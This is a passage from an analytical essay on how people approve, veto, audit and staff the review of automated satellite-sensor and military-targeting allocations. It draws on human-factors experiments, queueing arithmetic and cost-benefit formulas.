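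Talbert would slow down selected decisions. One person would find a target and another would authorize the strike, after explaining in one sentence why the target qualifies. The software would also hide its confidence figure until the analyst had recorded a judgment. The vehicle experiments give some support to hiding the figure, since participants rejected less of the wrong advice when its label showed high confidence. Talbert also points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. The same would be true on a telescope crew's screen, and the difference in clicks is easy to fix.

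### Errors that approval stopped

Case reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened. The Patriot shootdowns show that a trained operator can approve a false classification, and investigators could trace why. But case reports cannot show how often approval fails, because investigators start with disasters, and when an officer rejects a bad target there is usually no public record.

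Suppose officers approved 20 wrong targets during a campaign. If the software had proposed 220 wrong targets, the officers rejected 200 of them, or 91%. If it had proposed 22, they rejected two, or 9%. The damage and the news reports would be the same in both cases.

According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were deployed, which created possibly millions of chances for a unit to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns are few by comparison, but most of those chances probably involved no false classification, so the comparison doesn't show how well crews caught false classifications when they occurred.

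The number of strikes is an even worse measure of how well approval works. In O'Connor's article, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment says leaders have conflated speed and scale with victory. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, argues there that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results. Without checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. To calculate a rate, it would need to record every proposal, including those officers rejected, and establish which were wrong. That is harder for strikes than for telescope schedules, which a unit can replay.

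### Evidence that no sensor gathered

Even a perfect reviewer depends on what information was collected and shown to them. Talbert calls this problem the triage trap. The software filters out alternatives before the person looks, whereas in automation bias the person at least sees them. Talbert saw a small example in a training exercise, where an AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras gave low priority to the feed that showed a disguised man leaving. An analyst later found him by rewinding the recording. If a planner had turned that camera toward another door, it would not have recorded him.

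The Minab strike fits this problem only in part. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, which may help explain why the record grew so old. Officers are supposed to check old records against newer imagery, yet the imagery behind the strike was reportedly seven years old. But satellites had photographed the changes at the school, and at least one analyst had noticed them. The main failure was that this evidence never reached the target database. An officer reading the file could not have told whether it lacked evidence of a school because no sensor had covered the site or because an analyst's note had been lost.

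An invented example shows how much sensor allocation can matter. A command has 1,000 target files, 20 of them wrong, and enough satellite time to take new pictures of 600 sites before the first strike. The reviewers catch every error that a new picture reveals, but they have no other way to find errors.

| How the planner chooses the 600 sites | Wrong files that get a new picture | Highest possible correct rejection rate |
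|---|---|---|
| At random | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| By military importance, when most errors are in old files on minor sites | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| By the age of the last picture | 18 of 20 | 90% |

The reviewers are equally good in all three cases. Whoever chose the planner's weights, perhaps months earlier and without thinking about strike approval, determined how many errors the reviewers could catch. Training the reviewers or giving them more time would not raise that limit in any of the cases.

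Choosing by age alone would waste satellite time on old files for sites that nobody intends to strike. A better rule would give extra weight to old files on sites already on a strike list, much as AUTOTASKER did for objects with old orbital data. A targeting staff could also show the date of the last picture beside the approve button, so that an officer could hold back a target and request a new one. That request would be a sensor allocation too, and would compete with every other target waiting for the same satellite.

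## How many approvals a crew can give and what each is worth

An officer who checks every target file carefully will still fall behind if files arrive faster than one person can read them. The same is true of sensor allocations, and simple arithmetic gives the number of people an approval gate needs:

operators needed = (allocations per hour × seconds per approval) ÷ (3,600 × share of time an operator can safely be busy)

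The top line is how many seconds of approval work arrive each hour, and the bottom line is how many seconds of that work one operator can do.

### Staffing 1,000 targets

Suppose a planner follows 1,000 targets, the number DARPA set for its Oversight program. If we assume it observes each one every ten minutes, it makes 6,000 allocations an hour, or 100 a minute.

| Seconds per approval | Operators working without pause | Operators busy 70% of the time |
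|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 29 |
| 18 | 30 | 43 |
| 25 | 42 | 60 |

The 12 and 25 seconds were the time limits in one of the vehicle experiments. The 18 seconds is the average time for a correct decision when Gegoff and colleagues gave participants up to a minute and showed them only the software's final scores. The average fell to 13.5 seconds when participants also saw the calculations. All these times are for choosing between two vehicles, so a telescope operator will probably need longer.

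The table counts the people on duty at one time. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting leave and training. Twenty-nine posts need about 122 people, and 60 posts need about 252. The Space Force squadron that is to divide satellite capacity among the regional commands expects to have 61 posts in 2028.

The 70% figure comes from other kinds of work. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, treats a controller as overloaded at the same level, which is 42 minutes of recorded work in an hour. It leaves the other 30% for recovery and for tasks its simulator cannot record, such as generally monitoring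 the radar screen.

A sensor operator needs time away from approvals for similar reasons. One of MACHINA's users wanted to bring outside knowledge to final approval. Operators get that knowledge by telephone or in briefings, and an operator who approves proposals all day has no time to take it in. If other duties left only half of each hour for approvals, the 12-second case would need 40 operators.

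### Queues and surges

Twenty operators could keep up with 6,000 proposals an hour only if the proposals arrived evenly and every decision took exactly 12 seconds. In practice, both vary. Operators can't use a quiet half minute to work ahead on proposals that haven't arrived, and a busy half minute leaves a backlog. The less spare capacity a crew has, the longer the backlog lasts and the more likely another will form before it clears.

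In the standard textbook model, with random arrivals and decision times that vary widely, the average wait for one operator's attention is

wait = seconds per approval × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. As *u* approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero. With 12-second approvals, the wait is 28 seconds at 70% load, 108 seconds at 90% and almost 20 minutes at 99%.

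A crew can do much better by sharing one queue, so that whoever is free takes the next proposal. The same model gives these average waits for the 12-second case:

| Operators | Share of time busy | One shared queue | A separate queue for each operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 95% | 9 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 22 | 91% | 3 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 80% | Half a second | 48 seconds |
| 29 | 69% | Under a tenth of a second | 27 seconds |

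With a shared queue, an operator may follow satellite B for a week and learn how it usually behaves, but the next proposal about B will probably go to somebody else. If approval is supposed to draw on that kind of knowledge, the crew needs separate queues, or at least small groups, and has to accept longer waits.

Even with a shared queue, a crew sized for the average hour is too small for a surge. Suppose an alert makes the planner revise its schedule and send 600 extra proposals at once. At full speed, 29 operators approve 145 proposals a minute, which is 45 more than normally arrive, so they need about 13 minutes to clear the backlog. Twenty-one operators approve 105 a minute and need two hours. In the earlier example of a ship moving at 20 knots, a satellite picture centered on its last position was certain to include it for only about eight minutes. Surges also tend to come when something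 has happened, which is when a late observation does the most harm.

Air traffic planners allow for this in advance. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* gives the example of a sector that can safely handle 45 aircraft an hour in smooth, level flow. Planners might lower the limit to 38 to account for waves of traffic, or to 30 if a seasonal airport is likely to add many departures and arrivals.

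People also change as the load rises, which the textbook model ignores. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) models an operator whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. As *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) explains the result, the best rule for keeping such a queue stable is to give an idle operator a new task only if their recent workload is below a threshold. This is a theorem about a simplified operator with equal-sized tasks, not a finding about people, but it suggests that a planner should hold back routine proposals after a surge, even when somebody appears to be free.

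*Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) presents a mathematical model in which a person helping several drones becomes more likely to ignore a request when overloaded. An overloaded crew might therefore leave some proposals unanswered and answer others late.

### How many vehicles one person can run

Robotics researchers have approached the same limit by asking how many machines one person can manage, a number they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. In the form that Cummings and Mitchell use,

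fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The added 1 is the robot the person is handling at the moment. In the example above, each target takes 12 seconds of attention in every 600, so its neglect time is 588 seconds and the fan-out is 50. One thousand targets therefore require 20 operators, which matches the staffing formula's result for people who never pause.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) divided interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, recalling its situation, working out what to do and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command took up little of that time when there were several robots, so a telescope crew would save little by replacing two clicks with one. They also expected choosing and recalling to take longer as the number of robots grew, so an approval that takes 12 seconds with 50 targets may take longer with 500.

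An earlier attempt to measure neglect time overestimated it because people stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust a robot to cope. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separated how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate what people achieve.

Cummings and Mitchell made a different correction, for waiting:

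fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes both the time a vehicle spends in the operator's queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. In an experiment to measure both, 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. Waiting averaged 264 seconds for problems the operator had not noticed and 35 seconds in the queue. Including these waits lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% reduction was for a version with a veto window, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator stopped them within 30 seconds.

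Those percentages are rough because only three people used each version of the software. The unnoticed waits would probably be shorter at an approval gate, where each proposal appears on the screen, than in a task where people had to spot a drone flying into danger. These waits matter more for an operator who watches totals and has to notice that 30 targets have gone unobserved.

Fan-out is not a strict limit either. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate, and the robots covered much more area under a better rule for which one to serve next than under first come, first served. But the area those robots surveyed would still be there later, unlike a satellite's view of a moving target.

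Experiments with experienced drone operators show how much the limit depends on the job. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) had five Israeli reservists check the health of several aircraft at once. Checking five aircraft with a paper checklist exhausted them within an hour. A display that marked abnormal values and showed all the aircraft together cut the time for each check from five minutes to two, and with further improvements one person could supervise about 15 aircraft.

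Controlling what the aircraft watched was much harder. Ten operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline, and only three of the operators had any success. Operators given four video feeds felt lost, and some ignored the fourth. Approving a sensor allocation is like the health check if the screen can flag what is wrong, and like the camera task if the operator has to understand the scene. There were very few participants, but the gap between 15 drones and three is large enough to make any general figure for "drones per operator" suspect.

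Such figures also tend to leave people out, and the staffing formula likewise counts only the people who give approvals. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes field experiments for a DARPA program on drone swarms in which the team divided the human work into five roles, including a commander who set objectives and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health.

### The value of one approval

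A unit that can afford 29 operators still has to ask whether their approvals do more good than harm. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are bad, *r* the correct rejection rate and *h* the hit rate. *L* is the loss from carrying out a bad plan, *K* the loss from refusing a good one, and *C* the average cost of delaying a proposal. Compared with letting every plan through, approval pays if

*p* × *r* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*) × *K* + *C*

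The left side is the damage that operators prevent, and the right side is the damage they do by refusing good plans plus any harm from the wait. For example, suppose the hit rate is 92% and the correct rejection rate is 70%, close to the rates in the vehicle experiments, and waiting does no harm.

| Per 1,000 proposals | 20% are bad | 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans rejected | 140 | 7 |
| Good plans refused | 64 | 79 |
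| Approval pays if *L* is more than | 0.46 × *K* | 11.3 × *K* |

The operators are equally skilled in both columns. With the better planner, their review is worth having only if a bad plan does more than 11 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

The telescope example from the first section gives possible values for *L* and *K*. If satellite A's maneuver was a real concern, the new plan was worth 14 and the old one 10, so refusing the new plan would lose 4. If the maneuver was routine and A was still worth only 2, the new plan was worth 7, so accepting it would lose 3. *L* is then three quarters of *K*, and human approval is worthwhile only if more than about 13% of such proposals are bad.

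If a proposal might provoke another country or cause a missed warning, wrongly approving it could do 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing it. Requiring approval for such proposals would then be worthwhile even if only one in 850 were bad. With the same crew and planner, an approval gate can therefore be justified for some allocations and not for others.

Delay matters more as planners improve, because approval delays every proposal but can prevent losses only from the bad ones. Each unit of *C* adds about 7 units to the loss that approval must prevent to be worthwhile when 20% of proposals are bad, and about 143 units when 1% are bad.

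Refusing fewer good plans also becomes more important than catching more bad ones. In the 1% case, raising the correct rejection rate to 100% would lower the threshold only from 11.3 to 7.9 times *K*, while raising the hit rate to 99% would lower it to 1.4 times *K*. This makes the results on transparency more encouraging. Tatasciore and colleagues found that the hit rate rose from 88% to 92% with high transparency. With *r* held at 70%, that rise would lower the threshold from 17 to 11.3 times *K*, although operators would catch no more errors than before.

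Other measured rates give much worse results. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated aid's recommended maneuver 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they correctly rejected 43.4% of the wrong recommendations. At those rates, with 1% of proposals bad, approval is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 56 times *K*.

Shortening each approval affects operators' error rates as well as staffing. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that time pressure lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points when a target was present and by 4 points when it was absent. If rushing lowered sensor operators' accuracy by 9.4 points on bad plans and 4 points on good ones, the 1% threshold would rise from 11.3 to almost 20 times *K*. Cutting approvals from 25 seconds to 12 would reduce the number of operators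 needed from 60 to 29, but their approvals might then be too inaccurate to justify employing them.

### What happens when errors are rare

Experiments on visual search show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The comparison so far assumes instead that people catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the best-known result, from Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Professionals have the same problem, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which cites studies of radiologists and airport screeners.

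If an operator's correct rejection rate fell from 70% to 50% and nothing else changed, the threshold in the 1% case would rise from 11.3 to 15.8 times *K*. But the operator would probably also reject fewer good plans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the rarity of targets had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell them from non-targets, but made people much more willing to answer that no target was there. The equivalent for an approver is a stronger tendency to approve plans, whether good or bad.

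Suppose the operator keeps the same sensitivity but shifts the criterion by half a unit toward agreeing. The hit rate rises from 92% to 97%, and the correct rejection rate falls from 70% to 51%. For everyday allocations, this reduces the damage the operator does. But the shift makes approval less valuable once a bad plan does more than about 27 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. It therefore does the most harm in the cases that best justify an approval gate, where a rare mistake would be very serious.

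The size of the shift in a sensor crew is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, and telescope operators seldom get that feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some weak results were never published. In sorting tasks without feedback, people sometimes shift in the opposite direction and count more things as targets. An operator with an excellent planner might similarly start rejecting plans that would once have seemed fine.

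Searching a picture also differs from judging a plan, but research on people who monitor automation has found a similar pattern. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Lapses of attention may be part of the cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 60 people, with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches, and attributes most of the misses to mind wandering.

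The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also produced more false alarms, which are a serious drawback in the 1% case.

### Lines in a schedule are not separate decisions

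Both formulas treat each allocation as a separate proposal with its own gain or loss. But when a planner optimizes a schedule as a whole, an allocation has no single value of *L* or *K*, because the effect of refusing it depends on what else the operator refuses. In the first section's example, rejecting the first of two linked moves but accepting the second gave a worse result than either complete plan.

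An operator with a 92% hit rate will wrongly reject about five lines, on average, in a 60-line schedule with no errors. If the decisions are independent, the chance of accepting all 60 lines is 0.92^60, or less than 1%, so an operator judging line by line would damage nearly every good schedule of that length.

The planner can reschedule around the refusals, but this gives the operator new lines to approve. When 1% of proposals are bad, this operator refuses 8.6% of all proposals. If each refusal makes the planner change three other lines, and the operator refuses those at the same rate, the total number of approvals rises by about 35% and the required crew grows from 29 to 39. If each refusal changes 12 other lines, every round produces more work than the one before and the crew never finishes.

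Cummings and Mitchell saw this on a small scale when one version of their software recommended changes to relieve busy periods in the drones' schedule. Each recommendation solved the conflict it addressed but sometimes created another. Participants fixated on perfecting the schedule, noticed less of what was happening to the drones, and had long queues when several difficult changes came late in the session.

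Line-by-line approval has a further weakness in sensor allocation, where many errors are omissions. If the planner leaves out an object it should have watched, the schedule contains no line to reject. If half of a planner's errors are omissions, someone who catches 70% of the visible errors has an overall correct rejection rate of 35%, and the threshold in the 1% case doubles to about 23 times *K*.

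### Replacing assumptions with measurements

Most of the numbers in the staffing example could come from a system's own records. A log of proposals would give the hourly rate, the size of surges, and the number of proposals that only continue what a sensor was already doing. It might also show that one approval can reasonably cover two hours of looks at the same ship, which would cut the 6,000 an hour to 500. Time stamps would give the seconds per approval. To find a safe workload, a unit could vary the pace in a simulator and see where the correct rejection rate starts to fall.

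Measuring *r* and *h* requires plans whose quality is known. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar test in a distant field, in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of planted errors (29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest) and raised false alarms on 10% of correct ratings. If sensor operators are also better at spotting more harmful mistakes, the formula undervalues their approval, because it applies one average rate to all mistakes. Operators could instead be worse at spotting these mistakes, since a wrong input can do great harm without being visible on the screen.

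The experts in that test rarely acted on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A unit should therefore count the plans its operators reject, not the ones they say they doubted.

With 100 planted errors, a measured correct rejection rate of 70% would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. Planting the errors close together would save time, but it would also make errors common, which would probably lead the unit to overestimate how many its crew catches on an ordinary night. Planting errors is also unlikely to make the crew much better at catching them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

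The true share of bad proposals is harder to establish. Replaying past nights with known outcomes would reveal many of the bad plans, but not those whose consequences nobody recorded. The replay would also give *L* and *K* for ordinary catalog work, measured for example in hours of lost custody. When delay is negligible, only the ratio of *L* to *K* matters, so nobody has to decide what an hour of custody is worth.

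A commander has to judge how great the loss would be from provoking another country or missing the warning of an attack, because replays can't measure it. The formula can only show how large that loss would need to be for an approval to be worthwhile.

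## Approving priorities, exceptions or samples instead of every allocation

A unit that lacks the staff to approve every allocation, or finds that doing so does more harm than good, can have people approve priorities, exceptions or samples instead. It can also combine these methods, since they catch different errors.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
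|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities and limits set in advance | What matters most, and what the planner may never do | Conflicts with the commander's aims that somebody foresaw | Aims nobody wrote down, wrong inputs |
| Approval of a previewed schedule | Whether the plan as a whole is acceptable | Neglected objects, bad trade-offs | Wrong inputs behind the preview, later surprises |
| Review of flagged exceptions | Whether an unusual allocation should go ahead | Faults that match a flagging rule | Faults that look normal to the software |
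| Veto window | Whether to stop a plan | Visible errors, while somebody is watching | Errors that arrive while the operator is busy |
| Audit of a sample | Whether past allocations were sound | Recurring faults | Most individual errors |

### Setting priorities and limits

Clare, Cummings and colleagues ran the closest test of priority setting in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Thirty people, only one of them with military service, each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and sometimes destroyed hostile ones. The planner scored schedules on five goals, such as covering new ground, tracking known targets and saving fuel. One group worked with fixed weights, another could prioritize one goal at a time, and the third could prioritize any combination. In one of the two 20-minute missions, the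 orders changed every five minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in how much ground they covered or how many targets they found, tracked and destroyed. People who could combine goals were more confident and answered questions about the mission more accurately than the others. Setting priorities therefore seems to have kept them better informed, but there is no evidence that it improved the allocations. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

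The single-goal group found more targets in the first five minutes, when the orders put searching first. It was also the only group that broke its orders. Three people in it destroyed a hostile target during the ten minutes when the orders forbade it. The software could not launch a missile without the operator's approval, so the three must have approved forbidden launches. A limit in the planner would have blocked those launches if somebody had entered it in time.

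A planner can satisfy the stated priorities and still miss the commander's purpose. When an operator in this experiment gave priority only to covering ground, the planner freed vehicles for the search by no longer actively tracking the targets it had already found. A commander who orders a search usually also wants to know where the enemy is now. Or suppose a commander gives satellite B top priority to warn an allied spacecraft of B's approach. A planner that counts looks might schedule 40 early in the night, when B is easy to see, and none in the two hours before its closest pass.

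Writing better goals helps only up to a point. Clare and colleagues describe a scheduler for the Air Force's satellite control network whose developers, Howe and colleagues, argued that nobody could write down everything a human scheduler values, partly because the algorithm lacks some of the information people use. Clare and colleagues also describe an experiment in which six people planned drone missions using different interfaces, some of which let them adjust the planner's weights. The best plans, judged by mission time and target value, came from an interface with fixed weights. But the participants had also been weighing risk in their own way, so a lower score could mean either that they had planned badly or that they had planned for something the score left out.

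Despite this weakness, setting priorities is probably the only way people can control very large numbers of allocations. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found it harder to manage more than six drones, and grouping the drones into teams let them direct a team's behavior instead of each aircraft's. In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) present a design for managing several uncrewed aircraft from a fighter cockpit, and they expect people to keep defining objectives and setting priorities.

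### Approving a schedule after a preview

A preview lets the operator judge linked moves together. It can also reveal omissions, but only if it lists them. In the first section's example, the line "C: no observation tonight, last seen three nights ago" would show the operator an omission that was not visible from the accept and reject buttons.

MACHINA's users asked for a way to preview how a schedule would unfold, and the vehicle planner that Clare and colleagues used had a similar feature. It displayed the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy side by side, with the area each would search and the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks each would carry out. An operator could drag an unassigned task into the working copy, and the planner would try to fit it in and show the effect on everything else before the operator committed to the change. The display didn't satisfy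 everyone. One participant wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Every group had this display, so the experiment does not show how much it helped.

The preview uses the same inputs as the schedule, so if the cloud forecast is wrong, the preview will show a successful observation that will not happen.

Frequent previews can also overload the operator. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of replanning and found that rapid replanning could raise workload and lower the whole vehicle network's performance. Operators caused both problems when they ignored the software's prompts and replanned rapidly on their own. A telescope crew would probably do better approving a schedule every few hours, with a separate procedure for urgent changes.

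### Reviewing only exceptions

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception to Frederick Taylor, an early writer on industrial management. In 1911 he recommended that an assistant go through all the reports and point out the unusually good and bad results to the manager. Software now does the assistant's work. To study the idea in air traffic control, Dekker and Woods had working controllers, pilots and dispatchers resolve simulated incidents under proposed rules that would let aircraft choose their own routes.

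Intervening early was hard for the controllers to justify because it restricted traffic and added to their own work, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. Automatic alerts did not solve this, because their thresholds typically made them come too early or too late. An alert about uncertainty in an object's position could have the same problem. If it sounds when the uncertainty reaches half the telescope's field of view, most of the objects that trigger it may be due for a routine look anyway. At 95% of the field of view, there may be no telescope free before the object is lost.

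Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is unexpected behavior in the process itself, from an exception, meaning that whoever is handling the process is not coping. A missed observation of satellite B is an anomaly, but it needs a person's attention only if the planner has not found B another slot in time. Alerting the crew only then would interrupt them much less often.

The greatest weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the planner to flag its own unusual cases. Suppose the planner makes 6,000 allocations an hour, as in the earlier staffing example, of which 60 are bad, and it flags 120 for review. Two operators could spend 30 seconds on each flagged allocation and have half their time free. If the flags include 36 of the bad allocations and the operators reject 70% of those, they stop about 25 of the 60, an overall correct rejection rate of 42%. But if the errors come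 from a wrong input that the planner accepts as correct, the flags may do no better than chance and include only one of the 60. The operators would be just as busy and might not notice the problem.

When VISTA's developers swapped two sensor labels, for example, its performance fell sharply while its choices still looked ordinary. A flag based on the planner's own confidence would probably have missed the fault. Flags from a separate check are more useful, although someone has to think of the check beforehand. It could be based on the time since each important target was last seen, or on a large disagreement with a simpler planner.

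An operator alerted to a problem may also not know what to do about it. Dekker and Woods recount a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let problems escalate because they did not know how their intervention would interact with the machine's corrections. An operator who moves a telescope by hand while the planner is already rearranging the schedule could have the same difficulty.

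### A veto window compared with approval

Heath Ruff and colleagues ran some of the earliest experiments comparing approval with veto, in which people supervised up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that approval produced the best performance and awareness in the 2002 study, but that a later study found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell also criticize both studies for applying one level of automation to flying, navigation and mission management together, which makes it hard to tell which part of the job benefited from approval.

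Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, made a closer comparison in a surveillance task. Forty-one people worked with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers to be labeled friendly, enemy or neutral. In the approval version, the software chose a label and waited for the person to confirm it. In the version the researchers called veto, the software confirmed its own labels and the person could change them later.

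| | Approval | "Veto" |
|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who then chose an unsafe convoy route | 1 of 41 | 2 of 41 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant, and the last row is too small to mean much. However, in the veto version, people left more of the software's wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the targets the software had missed. This result matters most for oversight, but it is only suggestive, because each mission contained just two wrong labels and Rebensky and colleagues report no significance test for it. They also excluded six people with unusually high or low trust in the software, whose checking may have differed most.

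The labels took effect at once, so this "veto" was a review afterwards. Cummings and Mitchell tested a true 30-second veto window in the four-drone experiment from the previous section. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that this version did best on several measures, including the time drones spent waiting for attention.

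The version with the veto window also had more wrongly destroyed targets than two of the other three versions. During the mission, operators received text messages that certain targets were no longer to be attacked, but the drones would still fire unless the operator stepped in. Cummings and Mitchell think automation bias may be the cause, because operators with the veto window otherwise had the best grasp of current events. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment had few participants and only eight wrong strikes. Seven of the eight came in the busier session, which suggests that workload mattered more than the type of control.

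Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto window may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but more appropriate for reconnaissance, where a mistake is less dangerous. This inference is reasonable for most sensor allocations, though they did not test it on any.

Approval is not a reliable safeguard either. In *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, 30 pilots flew simulated descents in which the aircraft's automation proposed actions that conflicted with air traffic clearances, or the clearances contained incompatible goals. The pilots often missed the conflict and allowed the action, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. An operator could similarly miss a conflict when a planner moves a second telescope as a side effect of moving the first.

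The clearest difference between an approval gate and a veto window is that, when nobody answers, the gate blocks a plan and the window lets it proceed. If an overloaded crew leaves 100 plans unanswered and one is bad, the gate blocks 99 good plans to stop the bad one, while the window lets all 100 through. The veto window does less damage unless a bad plan is more than 99 times as harmful as wrongly refusing a good one. If 20 of the 100 were bad, that threshold would be only four times.

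The length of the window matters too. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people in automated vehicles often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. A sensor operator's job is different, but if recovery takes nearly as long, a 30-second window leaves almost no time for an operator who was on the telephone when it opened. The window can be longer without delaying the schedule when the planner finishes that night's plan at noon.

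### Auditing a sample

Reviewers who audit past allocations don't delay anything, so they can take much longer over each one. Suppose 1% of allocations are bad, and careful reviewers catch 90% of the bad ones they examine. Each randomly chosen review then has a 0.9% chance of finding a bad allocation, and the chance that 300 reviews in a day find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.90)^300 = 1 − 0.991^300 ≈ 93%

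On average, the reviewers would find 2.7 bad allocations. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 10 hours, which two people could share. Even if the reviewers caught only half of the bad allocations they examined, they would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one.

The audit would not stop individual errors. At 6,000 allocations an hour, the planner makes 144,000 a day, of which 1,440 are bad. The reviewers would find two or three of these, after the observations had taken place. An audit protects future allocations if somebody traces each error it finds to its cause and fixes that cause. For example, a wrong priority for rocket body C might have spoiled hundreds of allocations, and correcting it would prevent the same error in later ones.

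Rarer faults take longer to find. A fault that affects one allocation in 1,000 has a 24% chance of being found on a given day and an 85% chance within a week. If a fault affects only one allocation a day, the audit would find it about once every year and a half. Sampling therefore does not protect against a single disastrous observation.

The reviewers can improve these odds by choosing some allocations deliberately instead of sampling them all at random. Suppose one telescope makes 500 allocations a day and half of them are bad because of a faulty setting. The random sample would include about one allocation from that telescope and have a 37% chance of revealing the fault that day. Reserving ten reviews for that telescope would almost certainly reveal it. Some reviews should start from targets instead of allocations, because no sample of allocations can include a look that the planner never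 scheduled. A reviewer could pick 20 objects at random and check when a sensor last observed each one.

False alarms are the other practical difficulty. If the reviewers wrongly object to 2% of the good allocations, they will report about six false findings a day along with the two or three real ones. A second reviewer would have to check each finding before anyone changed the planner's settings.

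### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

The 90% catch rate in this example is an assumption, and a generous one given how often people in the experiments accepted bad advice. A unit can measure the real rate by planting errors. Airport security routinely does this with threat image projection. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. This gives supervisors a detection rate for each screener without waiting for a real smuggling attempt.

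Planting test errors is safer in an audit than at an approval gate. If an operator approves a planted bad schedule, the software has to withdraw it before it reaches a telescope, or the test causes a real error. An auditor who misses a planted error in last week's records does no damage.

Three planted errors a day would add six minutes of work. After 30 days the unit would have 90 of them, enough to measure a catch rate of 90% to within about six percentage points. It could then use the catch rate to correct the audit's results. If the reviewers found 81 real errors in 9,000 allocations and caught 90% of the planted ones, the best estimate is that the sample contained 90 real errors, an error rate of 1%.

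This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A slightly outdated orbit is harder to plant and to notice than a priority of 90 typed in place of 9. The experts who checked ratings of teaching videos caught large planted errors much more often than small ones, so the mix of sizes can greatly change the result. Old faults that the unit has since traced, with the objects' names changed, would probably make the fairest test.

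The three planted errors a day also double the share of bad allocations reviewers see, from about 1% to 2%, which could make them slightly more alert. Immediate feedback can change their behavior too. Airport screeners learn their results right away, which keeps them informed but may also lead them to dismiss a real weapon as another test.

### Whether a tired person makes the system safer

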